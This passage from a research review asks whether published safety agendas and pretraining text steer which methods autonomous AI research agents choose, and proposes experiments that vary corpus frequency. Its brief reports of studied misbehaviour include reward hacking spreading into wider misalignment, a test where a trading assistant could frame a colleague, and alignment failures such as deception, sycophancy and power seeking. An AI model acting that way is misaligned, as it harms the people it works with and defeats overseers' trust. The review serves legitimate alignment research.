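Later results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one experiment in which documents about a developer's constitution improved agents' behaviour even after reinforcement learning, and another in which the benefits weakened when models had to resist active pressure. It also notes that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, which could be a problem for an agenda that says what researchers should not do.

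Findings also conflict on whether training documents can prevent emergent misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that they could stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour by training on documents that separated reward hacking from bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that such documents did not prevent this spread. Its tests included a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking securities rules.

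Some researchers have responded by adding more text earlier in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes attaching first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents, because later training can erode values that a model acquires only in post-training.

### How far the evidence extends to plans

A model that picks the honest option from a list of two might never propose it unprompted. The multiple-choice questions show the model both options, so they measure preference but not salience. The tests of agents partly address this problem, because the agents had to discover the opportunity to do harm. Li, Wichers and colleagues found a large effect in such tests, while OpenAI found none. But in those scenarios the agent faces one temptation during an assigned job and doesn't have to come up with a programme of work.

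The synthetic text is also unlike most human writing, since people rarely write thousands of documents about the same dilemma, each stating clearly what an AI did and why. The effect on the textbook questions shows that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions, but those questions still had the same author and format and covered similar risks. An ordinary essay would probably have less effect per token, especially if most of it was about something else.

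Objections based on model size are weaker than they were at the start of 2026. The Qwen models had 32 billion parameters, and the alignment researcher Edward James Young describes an experiment with the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron. Its documents said that AI systems could misbehave in a special mode, marked by a new token, but behaved well otherwise. These documents influenced where misbehaviour from later training appeared. In Anthropic's experiment, the documents about reward hacking increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models.

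A more serious concern is that extensive post-training may weaken the effect of pretraining text in leading models. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) argues that models will imitate characters from pretraining less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that no formal argument connects a training stage's share of computing power to its share of influence over a model's values. OpenAI's results support the prediction for realistic agents, but OpenAI tested only one set of documents, and the effect might have lasted longer if the models had been pretrained on similar text from the start.

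### From good conduct to research priorities

Even if text about AI had a large and lasting effect on a model's behaviour, that would not show that it can steer the model towards one safety agenda over another. In one of Tice and colleagues' questions, the model divides computing resources between safety and capabilities research, and the aligned choice is to keep or increase safety's share. In another, the model can help interpretability researchers by telling them what it knows about its own workings. A model could give the aligned answer to both and still not prefer working on interpretability to working on oversight, since a well-intentioned researcher could choose either.

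Text about AI could affect a model's choice between safety methods less than it affects the model's conduct, because each document in these experiments described a dilemma and endorsed one answer, while papers on interpretability seldom say that an AI should choose interpretability over oversight. A model might learn a lot about both fields without coming to prefer either. But the effect could also be larger, because developers have little reason to train models to prefer one safety method, so post-training might leave a preference from the pretraining data intact.

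The amounts of text are also far larger than most authors could produce. One percent of the pretraining text for Olmo 3 would be about 59 billion tokens, or roughly 900,000 reports of 50,000 words each. The 41 million tokens in the Model Spec experiment would fill only about 600 such reports, but Li, Wichers and colleagues could place them immediately before post-training and choose examples to go with them. A developer can do the same with text about a safety agenda. An outside author can publish more text about the agenda but usually can't control when, or how often, a model trains on it.

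## Do published safety agendas steer what autonomous models work on?

People write safety agendas to influence what researchers work on, and some of those researchers are now AI agents. An agent given a week of computing time and asked to make AI safer has to choose a problem, such as how to halt a misbehaving system, and then a method, such as a shutdown drill. If someone assigns the problem, the agent chooses only the method.

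In some experiments, models could do whatever they liked, but few of their activities involved safety research. In others, people assigned safety problems and agents chose their own methods. None of these experiments gave an agent resources and a free choice between safety agendas, so any conclusion about how agents choose agendas is an inference from how they chose activities and methods.

### Agents with no assignment

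In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as agents. Szeider told each agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agents could save notes and message a human operator but couldn't run code. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final message in one cycle became its starting point in the next.

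Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the projects came close to safety research. An o3 agent wrote an outline of how ant colonies behave, then designed a search algorithm that marks bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a simulation to test whether the same idea could steer a learning system away from dangerous actions, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

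Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, but did not test this. Overall corpus frequency is a poor explanation, because 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent's own nature, which must be a tiny share of what people write about. Frequency within a particular context might explain the patterns better, since in stories about an AI with nothing to do, the AI may often start to wonder what it is.

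The prompt and the operator also pushed agents in this direction. The prompt included the words "You exist in cycles", which encourages them to reflect on their existence. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

All the models received the same prompt, so it can't explain the differences between them. But Szeider used sampling temperatures of 0.2 or lower, at which a model tends to give similar output on each run. Three matching runs are therefore weaker evidence of a stable preference than they would be at a higher temperature.

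A smaller model's choices look more like an effect of corpus frequency. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. The researchers say such tasks are common in its training data. This is plausible, since they are standard programming exercises, but the researchers did not count how often they appear there. Some of the repetition occurred simply because the agent failed to record that it had finished a task and then set itself the same one again.

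Newer models behave differently depending on whether they can only write or can also use tools. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write about anything they wanted. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. When the models were given "free time" with a terminal and web access, their activities varied much more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. If the same holds for research, models that propose similar projects might still work on different ones. But these sessions lasted at most ten turns, which is too short for a research project.

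Some agents do very little without instructions. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning ward staffing. The files in each workplace contained unfinished work. With open-ended prompts, the agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. The second figure ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, although more than half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate.

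The researchers also told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models named at least one piece of unfinished work in 59% of these runs, but worked on any in only 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87% of its runs. For most of these models, mentioning a problem was weak evidence that they would work on it. The agents said they needed instructions in about a third of the runs and had no way to contact a person, which may explain some of the inaction.

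### Tasks that models prefer

Wang and colleagues also offered models pairs of tasks and had them start on the one they chose. Many of these tasks came from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. The models favoured professional, scientific and technical jobs, and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance. They might therefore favour research in general, but we can't infer from these results which research they would pick.

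In another test, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Some were real questions from Quora, and others were "leisure" questions that the researchers generated from essays models had written freely. Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often, and all of them tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically large enough that a model would choose the most popular one 97% of the time.

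This counts against the simplest form of the repetition view, because people presumably write far more about products than about the topics of these essays, such as stillness and imperfection. But a language model wrote the leisure questions, so the models may have been responding to a familiar style. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often either kind of question appears in a corpus, and they had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the preferences came from pretraining or post-training.

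Developers run similar tests on their own models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's favourite tasks included high-stakes ethical dilemmas, AI introspection and inventing fictional worlds. It disliked requests for help with harassment, sabotage or propaganda. It preferred difficult tasks more strongly than the other models tested did, and was the first to show a significant preference for tasks with more autonomy. These preferences might lead a model to choose an ambitious safety problem over a routine one, but they wouldn't determine which of two ambitious agendas it chose.

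The tone in which a task is presented can also affect whether a model chooses it. Earlier Claude models avoided tasks presented coldly or contemptuously, but Anthropic found no such aversion in Claude Sonnet 5. Tests of whether models prefer one agenda to another should therefore describe both in the same tone.

A model's preferences can also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) identified a pattern in two models' internal activity that predicted which task they would choose. In one of the models, strengthening or weakening this pattern strongly affected which task it completed. The pattern normally gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but this reversed when the model was playing an evil character. If training text changes the character a model plays, it might also change which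 problems the model prefers to work on, although the experiment didn't test this with safety research.

Copies of the same model may also make similar choices. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with people who were free to choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most models either kept using the first solution they found or performed poorly, with little variation between copies. A thousand copies of one agent might produce much less varied research than a thousand people would.

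### Nine agents on one safety problem

The two largest experiments on methods come from Anthropic's fellows programme. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that resembles supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors. A weak model labels some training examples, often wrongly, and the agents must find a way to train a stronger model on those labels. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23.

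The researchers then ran two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The agents in each team worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. In one team, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The other team received no directions.

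Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, such as self-training (training a model on its own predictions), data filtering, and combining several models. The researchers measured how widely the agents were spread across these families with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is the share of agents working in a family, and the sum covers all families in use. The entropy is 3.17 bits if all nine agents work in different families, 0.92 bits if six work in one family and three in another, and 0 if all nine work in the same family.

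The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training, while the agents with directions continued to explore a wider range. The team with directions scored 0.97 after five days. The team without directions made much less progress but still reached nearly three times the human score.

Even if the agents copied one another's early successes, that can't be the whole reason they crowded together. During development, the researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas before any experiment had produced results to copy, and this pool was also heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Wen and colleagues caution that they did not confirm their development findings at full scale.

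The repetition view predicts this skew if more has been written about self-training than about the other options, but nobody has measured whether that is so. Self-training is also a natural choice for a capable model with unreliable labels, so an agent might think of it first because it fits the problem. The agents also had the code for the researchers' own baseline methods and may have taken ideas from it.

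The effect of the starting directions supports the context view. Even a vague suggestion kept agents working on different kinds of methods throughout a five-day experiment. Some agents also succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail. This comparison used only one team of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten alignment failures. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, power seeking, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training).

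For each failure, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of published methods, explaining how each one works and how to reproduce it. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked on the failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of its team's results, searched the web again, and ranked a few candidate methods. It described its choice in a short paper with at least five references, then used the method to train a small model for about half an hour.

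The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the methods for any one failure were often very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach that Jerry Wei and others published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks, agents combined ordinary safety training with changes to the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusals.

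Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to "the dominant literature". If they are right, published work already influences what automated researchers do. But a paper on how to reduce sycophancy is not a safety agenda, and an automated researcher could choose the most published method for other reasons.

### Did the literature cause the convergence?

The favourite method varied by failure, which fits the frequency explanation. If only a method's overall frequency mattered, the same method should have been the favourite for every failure. If frequency mattered here, the relevant count was probably how often people write about a method as a solution to that particular failure. Kandpal and colleagues found something similar for recall, which depended on how many documents mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. Chen and colleagues did not count how many papers pair each method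 with each failure.

The agents' own results can't explain the convergence on sycophancy. That team proposed at least 150 methods, and 2% of 150 is only three, so the agents must have used the 2023 approach in most of their first proposals, before they had many results to learn from. Something else must have led them to it, such as their training, the survey, their web searches or the rules of the experiment.

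The rules barred agents from writing the training answers themselves or using a larger model to produce them, and allowed only one graphics processor for each half-hour of training. The target model's own answers were therefore a convenient source of data, and 74% of all the methods used them. Chen and colleagues also say the limits on computing explain why agents seldom chose reinforcement learning. An agent might have settled on a similar method even without reading the 2023 paper.

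The method also worked well. In separate runs on sycophancy, the researchers restricted which methods agents could try and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the agents closed. Agents that could train only on example answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could create their own data. This rose to 18.7% when they could also use a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a copy of itself. Agents without either restriction reached 26.4%. An agent with good judgment might therefore choose the same kind of method as one that follows the literature.

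### Text in context and text in the weights

If the literature did lead the agents to these methods, it could have done so in two ways. Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned about the 2023 approach in training. The agents could also read about published methods in the survey just before choosing. Frequency in pretraining data matters directly only in the first case.

The librarians make the two harder to separate because they were also language models, so their training may have affected what they searched for and which papers they included. A method that was common in the training data could then have reached the agents through the survey.

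Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time in further runs on sycophancy. The table shows how much of the gap was closed by the best of the first 150 methods that the researchers scored.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| Everything except one another's results | 17.1% |
| A survey prepared in advance, but no internet | 29.4% |
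| Neither the survey nor the internet | 20.7% |

The last two rows, both from runs without internet access, suggest that the survey improved results by almost nine percentage points. Removing internet access did not detectably hurt results as long as the agents had a survey. However, each figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, its results varied by more than the differences in the table.

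Even precise scores wouldn't show why agents chose particular methods. Without the survey, agents might have picked the same 2023 approach and implemented it less well, or picked different methods that scored lower.

Chen and colleagues could learn more by sorting the methods from the run without the survey or internet access, as they did for the main experiment. If about 98% still followed the 2023 approach, the agents would not have needed the survey to converge on it. A much lower share would suggest that the survey had a large influence, although one run would not prove it. To test whether frequency in the training data was responsible, researchers would need to compare models trained before and after a method became popular, or add text about the method to a model's training data.

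The April experiment gives a reason to expect some convergence without a survey. The ideas Claude generated in advance were skewed towards self-training, and those agents had no librarians. But Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a different problem, and it could have favoured self-training on its merits.

### Agents can leave the usual method

For two of the ten failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty (answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance), agents began by training on example answers. Around the middle of the run, they switched to preference optimisation because it was scoring better. Test results can therefore change an agent's first choice, as the context view predicts. However, both methods are standard, so the switch doesn't show that agents would find an obscure method.

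The agents can produce unusual methods when the rules require it. In two further runs, agents could test a method only if a judge with web access considered it surprising enough. This raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods did at least as well as the old ones on the benchmarks used to guide the search. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

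The agents could therefore find alternatives that they didn't normally propose. The limit seems to be salience, which a developer could address by asking for novelty. But this would help an obscure agenda only if the agents thought of it and the judge didn't dismiss it for other reasons.

Human researchers may also follow the literature. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The human ideas scored 36 for novelty on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, close to the scores of the agents' winning methods without the novelty rule. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core approach of training a model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it would give to a neutral question.

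The people and the agents knew much of the same research and worked under the same rules, so some agreement is unsurprising. The experiment had only about four human ideas per failure, which is too few to show whether people would have converged as strongly as the agents did.

### Why starting directions helped only once

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would make useful starting points. They compared 30 runs that each began with one human idea to 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so the ideas didn't improve the scores. But this doesn't establish whether the ideas changed what the agents worked on, since an agent could have kept or dropped its human idea and still reached a similar score.

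Another experiment did measure what agents worked on, using 21 teams of five agents that all tried to make a model resist jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea to share, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the agents' methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of the family distribution over each stretch of eleven methods.

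The entropy of methods across families was initially 1.9 bits for teams with five different ideas and 1.5 bits for teams that shared one, equivalent to an even spread over 3.7 and 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods in one family and one in another.

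In April, by contrast, different starting directions kept the agents working on different things. This may be because the April directions were vague, so an agent could try many methods without leaving its assigned area. The August ideas were complete proposals. The instructions told agents to implement the idea faithfully and improve it, but allowed them to abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Once an agent had tested its idea, the leaderboard gave it a reason to copy whichever method was ahead. April's agents could also share results and code, so sharing alone can't explain the difference.

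The value of variety also depends on the problem, and exploring more widely will help less when the usual methods work well. One of the strongest methods from April, which scored 0.93, combined a probe of the model's internal activity with a search that made random changes to the model and kept the helpful ones. The undirected agents clustered around other kinds of method, such as self-training. In August, familiar methods already worked fairly well, and the runs reached about 80% of their final score a quarter of the way through.

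Chen and colleagues report that, on average, variety stayed roughly flat during the main runs while scores rose. The pattern differed widely from one failure to another. Most teams settled on one type of method partway through, while those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring. The lack of a correlation between variety and scores doesn't show that more variety would have been useless, because the best score so far can only rise during a run.

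The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The benefit in the April study comes from comparing one directed team with one undirected team. The jailbreak result in the August study comes from seven teams of each kind, so it is more reliable for that problem. Neither study shows what would happen on a problem where the best method is both obscure and hard to test.

A developer might hope to protect neglected safety ideas by giving a few agents unusual starting points. The jailbreak result suggests that this could stop working after a few rounds if agents can see which method is doing best. Keeping each agent in an assigned broad area looks more promising.

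### How published work chooses the problems

People chose the problems in both studies, drawing on published work. The April study's problem came from earlier research on training strong models with weak supervision. The ten failures in the other study were chosen partly because other researchers had already studied them widely. Chen and colleagues also needed public benchmarks so that agents could measure their progress, and they note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark.

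An agenda can steer automated research without changing any model's training data. Suppose supporters of shutdown drills published a test that automatically scores how quickly and reliably an operator can halt a misbehaving system. A laboratory could assign that problem to its agents straight away, even if shutdown drills had never appeared in their training data. Agents might ignore another agenda that appears in thousands of documents because it offers no result they can measure.

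This route depends on people choosing the problems. In IdeaTaste, DeepSeek-V4-Flash often proposed work on the safety of AI scientists when it chose its own topics, but these were only proposals, and the prompt had specified the field. If developers start letting agents decide which safety problems deserve a benchmark, the ideas a model generates most readily could influence later research much more.

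## How to test whether an agenda's frequency changes a model's choices

In the largest experiments on automated safety research, agents mostly chose methods that already had a substantial literature. But those methods also worked well, and the agents could read about them just before choosing. A test of frequency has to vary the amount of training text about a method while holding influences like these constant.

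The test should change only an agenda's frequency in the corpus and measure how much this changes the share of a model's proposals that follow the agenda, and the share of its actual work that does. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 documents about shutdown drills proposes such drills in 2% of its answers, and an otherwise identical model trained on 10,000 proposes them in 4%. The effect on proposals is two percentage points. The odds slightly more than double when the number of documents increases tenfold, so the frequency elasticity of the odds is log 2.04 / log 10, or about 0.31.

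Everything except the agenda's frequency should stay the same. The extra documents should replace others of a similar kind, so that the size of the corpus and the total amount of writing about AI safety don't change. The model also shouldn't have web access, since a search would favour common topics.

Researchers also need to fix in advance a rule for deciding which proposals follow an agenda. Raters should apply it to each proposal's content rather than its wording, without knowing which model wrote the proposal. When an agent carries out research, the share of its experiments or computing time devoted to the agenda is a better measure than its stated plan, since an agent can propose one project and work on another.

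### Choosing which agendas to test

A study limited to famous agendas would have too little variation in frequency to reveal much. Two existing lists could supply a wider sample.

Arb Research's annual survey of technical AI safety work for the year to November 2025 sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas and lists the outputs of each. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, has 44 outputs. Control, which aims to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to cause harm, has 22. Causal abstractions, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, has three. Researchers could divide the agendas into three bands by number of outputs and draw ten at random from each, so that obscure agendas make up as much of the sample as popular ones.

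The output counts are good enough for drawing a sample, but they can't replace corpus counts. They cover one year, and the surveyors say they spent only about two hours on each entry. The survey groups work by shared methods, aims, or leaders and collaborators, so one entry can be a single technique and another the work of hundreds of people. A broad agenda will match more documents and proposals because more things count as part of it, so researchers should first rewrite each agenda as a project of similar scope.

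The other list, from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), reflects what experts consider important. It has 13 research areas under four headings: risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped revise it. Arb Research's survey does not cover societal resilience, which includes responding to AI incidents.

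Combining the lists would help separate frequency from merit, because some projects have expert support but little text about them, and others have the reverse. It wouldn't separate them completely, because the experts' ratings aren't independent of the literature.

### Comparing proposals with corpus counts

The design that takes the least compute requires no training. Researchers count the documents about each sampled agenda in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, then ask the model trained on that corpus for thousands of safety projects without naming any agenda. They then fit the same regression as for research topics, using expert ratings to measure merit and the share of recent documents to measure growth. The coefficient on the document count estimates the elasticity.

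This design has the advantage of testing real agendas in a fully trained model. It can show whether frequency predicts proposals better than merit or recency does. It can't show that frequency causes the proposals, because anything the ratings miss that makes people more likely to write about an agenda and models more likely to propose it will look like an effect of frequency. Random errors in the document counts would pull the estimated elasticity towards zero. With only a few dozen agendas, the estimate would also be imprecise.

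The probability that a model assigns to an agenda's name can be a misleading substitute for the model's actual proposals. Psychologists and linguists often use a similar measure called surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability in its context. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, show how surprisal can mislead. They compared it with people's novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words, using eight sizes of the Pythia model and 154 stages in the training of the smallest.

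In the smallest model, surprisal matched the novelty ratings best after only 128 training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But its correlation with word frequency was then 0.95, so surprisal measured little except how rare each word was. By the end of training, the correlation with frequency had fallen to about 0.60 and the correlation with novelty to 0.45. A count of how often each word appeared in the training data predicted novelty better than surprisal did at any stage.

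A model could assign a high probability to an agenda's name because the words in it are common, even if few documents discuss the agenda. Counting proposals by their content avoids this problem. If researchers use probabilities, they should control for the frequency of the individual words as well as that of the agenda.

### Comparing models from before and after an agenda

Some agendas appear suddenly, which creates a natural experiment. Arb Research describes emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training, as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. It lists 17 outputs in the agenda's first year. Researchers could turn off web access and compare how often models propose such work if their training data ends before the agenda appeared or after.

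A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new text with every other improvement in the later model. Researchers should therefore choose matched agendas that were about as common at the start and gained little new text, and subtract their change:

effect = (new agenda after − new agenda before) − (matched agendas after − matched agendas before)

If proposals about emergent misalignment rose from 1% to 5% while proposals about the matched agendas rose from 2% to 3%, the estimated effect would be three percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new text. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies it to successive versions of a single model, comparing text the model has trained on with text held out of training.

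That assumption is doubtful for safety agendas, because people usually start writing about a problem when it becomes more pressing. The Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a separate heading in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions were increasing. A later model might propose more work on resilience because it had learned about those incidents, even if the agenda had never appeared in its training data.

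Comparisons by date have caused problems in research on whether a model trained on a particular document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests in this field use older documents as the ones the model saw and newer documents as the ones it didn't. On several of these tests, simple classifiers with no access to the model did better than the best published methods, because old and new documents differ in topic and style. The dates also need checking, because people easily get release dates and training cutoffs wrong, as the dispute over memorised safety papers showed.

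The design is most useful for agendas that appeared for accidental reasons, such as a proposal that received a burst of publicity when nothing else in the field had changed. Even then, each pair of models gives only one comparison, and the developer probably changed the post-training as well as the data. Finding the same shift in models from several developers would make the result more convincing.

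### Tracing proposals back to training documents

Researchers can also start from a proposal the model has already made and look for its source. The simplest way is to search the corpus for long phrases from the proposal, then for passages that express the same idea in other words. They can also estimate a document's influence, which is how much less likely the model would have been to make the proposal without that document in its training data. This traditionally required training tens to thousands of models on different subsets of the data, but newer methods don't require retraining (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025, *Train Once, Answer All*).

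To learn how frequency affects a model's choices, researchers would trace a large random sample of its proposals back to the training data and add up the estimated influence of all the documents about each agenda. They should do the same for projects the model didn't propose, because almost any project will have some related documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Text matching can both overstate and understate a document's influence. A matching document may have had little effect if hundreds of others taught the same idea. A model can also produce text that matches nothing it has read. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of the passages in one test word for word, although it had never seen them in that form.

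*Rewriting History* tested how much of a model's learning of facts could be explained by the documents that mention them. It took facts that a model learned during one stretch of training, replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either part stopped the learning completely, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents. A search for "shutdown drill" might similarly miss much of the text that led a model to propose one.

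Single documents are especially hard to trace. Banaei and colleagues had a nearly ideal comparison because they could use a second model trained on the same data except for the documents in question. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, their main method still identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. Groups of documents were much easier to detect, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of the pairs. Estimates for a whole agenda should therefore be more reliable than a claim that one essay inspired one proposal.

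Tracing can suggest which documents matter, including some that never mention the agenda by name. It can't show what would have happened if the agenda had been ten times as common, because estimates of each existing document's influence don't reveal how a model would respond to thousands more.

### Changing the documents and training again

The most direct test is to add or remove documents, retrain, and compare the models. Kandpal and colleagues did this to study recall, and Tice and colleagues to study good and bad conduct. Removing text lets researchers test a real agenda, but they have to find all the text about it and may delete much else. Adding text about an invented agenda lets them control how often it appears.

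*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) is an early precedent. The researchers invented passages on subjects such as the government of Mars and inserted them into the training data while continuing to pretrain partly trained OLMo models. A passage appeared either once, ten times in identical words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between repeats.

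Each time the passage appeared, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct completion of sentences about it, then gradually forgot some of what it had gained. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model lost them faster, and after 2,000 steps the remaining improvements were similar. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold, meaning that if a fact appears too rarely, the model loses each gain before the fact appears again. If this applies to agendas, a few documents spread across a corpus might have no lasting effect, so an experiment should test several amounts of text.

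Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested how a model chooses between two ways of wording a sentence. English speakers say "she donated the books to the library" and avoid "she donated the library the books". The researchers further trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences that used ten verbs like "donate" in different proportions. They repeated each version with five random seeds and measured, in bits per word, how strongly the model preferred the usual form.

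| Change to the ten verbs | Change in preference for the usual form |
|---|---|
| Tripled the usual form | +0.73 |
| Made the two forms equally common | −0.43 |
| Tripled the unusual form | −0.29 |
| Balanced text about ten other verbs (control) | +0.03 |

The preference moved in the predicted direction each time, which is good evidence that the relative frequency of the two forms influenced the model. But the elasticity formula predicts that tripling either form would have an equally large effect, and the increase was 2.5 times as large as the decrease. Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that established forms suppress competing ones. They acknowledge that the original training data, which already favoured the usual forms, could also be responsible. Invented agendas would avoid this ambiguity because the original training data would contain neither of them.

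The experiment also has limits as a guide to testing agendas. It adjusted an already pretrained model instead of changing its pretraining, and all five repeats began from the same GPT-2. Choosing between two verb forms is far simpler than planning research.

Banaei and colleagues provide the closest template for an experiment on agendas. They repeated the official midtraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with some documents swapped. To choose the swaps, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then used a coin flip to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own, which was trained on otherwise identical data in the same order. Both models received the same post-training.

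A single appearance raised the average probability of each token in a new document by about 2%, and 89% of this effect remained after post-training. For arXiv papers that the researchers inserted between one and 32 times, each extra copy added about the same amount to the log probability. Under the elasticity formula, each tenfold increase in frequency instead adds the same amount to the log odds. The arXiv result may not carry over to proposals, but it is another reason to test more than two frequencies.

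Held-out documents also became more probable. The natural log probability per token rose by 0.042 for held-out research papers, and training on a paper itself added another 0.023. About 90% of the inserted text came from research papers, so the model had probably become better at predicting research papers in general. Thousands of documents about one safety agenda might likewise make a model propose more safety work of every kind. An experiment therefore needs at least one agenda that receives no documents.

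### A full experiment with two invented agendas

Suppose researchers invent two agendas. "Baton testing" splits a long task between two copies of a model and checks whether the second copy reports faults that the first left. "Ledger testing" has a model write down, before a task, what it expects to do, then compares that record with what it did.

The two agendas should be as equal in merit as researchers can make them. People who haven't seen the training documents would rate short descriptions of both for importance and feasibility, and the researchers would revise the descriptions until the ratings matched. The training documents would report equally good results at the same cost. Before inserting these documents, the researchers would search the corpus for both ideas under other names. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Hubble*, removing 7,540 documents that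 overlapped with the texts they planned to insert.

The researchers would then produce 10,000 documents about each agenda, with the same mix of articles, forum posts and technical papers. The documents should all differ, since models forget repeated copies faster. Each document should describe the work without saying that an AI ought to choose it, so that the experiment tests frequency and not persuasion.

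Each model would train on 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents about each of the two agendas, never the same number for both. The researchers would train one model for each of the 12 possible assignments. Documents about unrelated safety work would bring the inserted total to 11,000 for every model, and the documents about both agendas would be spread evenly through pretraining. All 12 models would then receive identical post-training, with the same examples in the same order.

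Swapping the amounts removes any remaining difference in merit or in the appeal of the names. Suppose a model that saw 1,000 documents about baton testing and 100 about ledger testing prefers baton testing by 3 to 1. In the swapped model, ledger testing wins by 2 to 1. With *L* standing for the log odds of choosing baton testing over ledger testing, the elasticity is:

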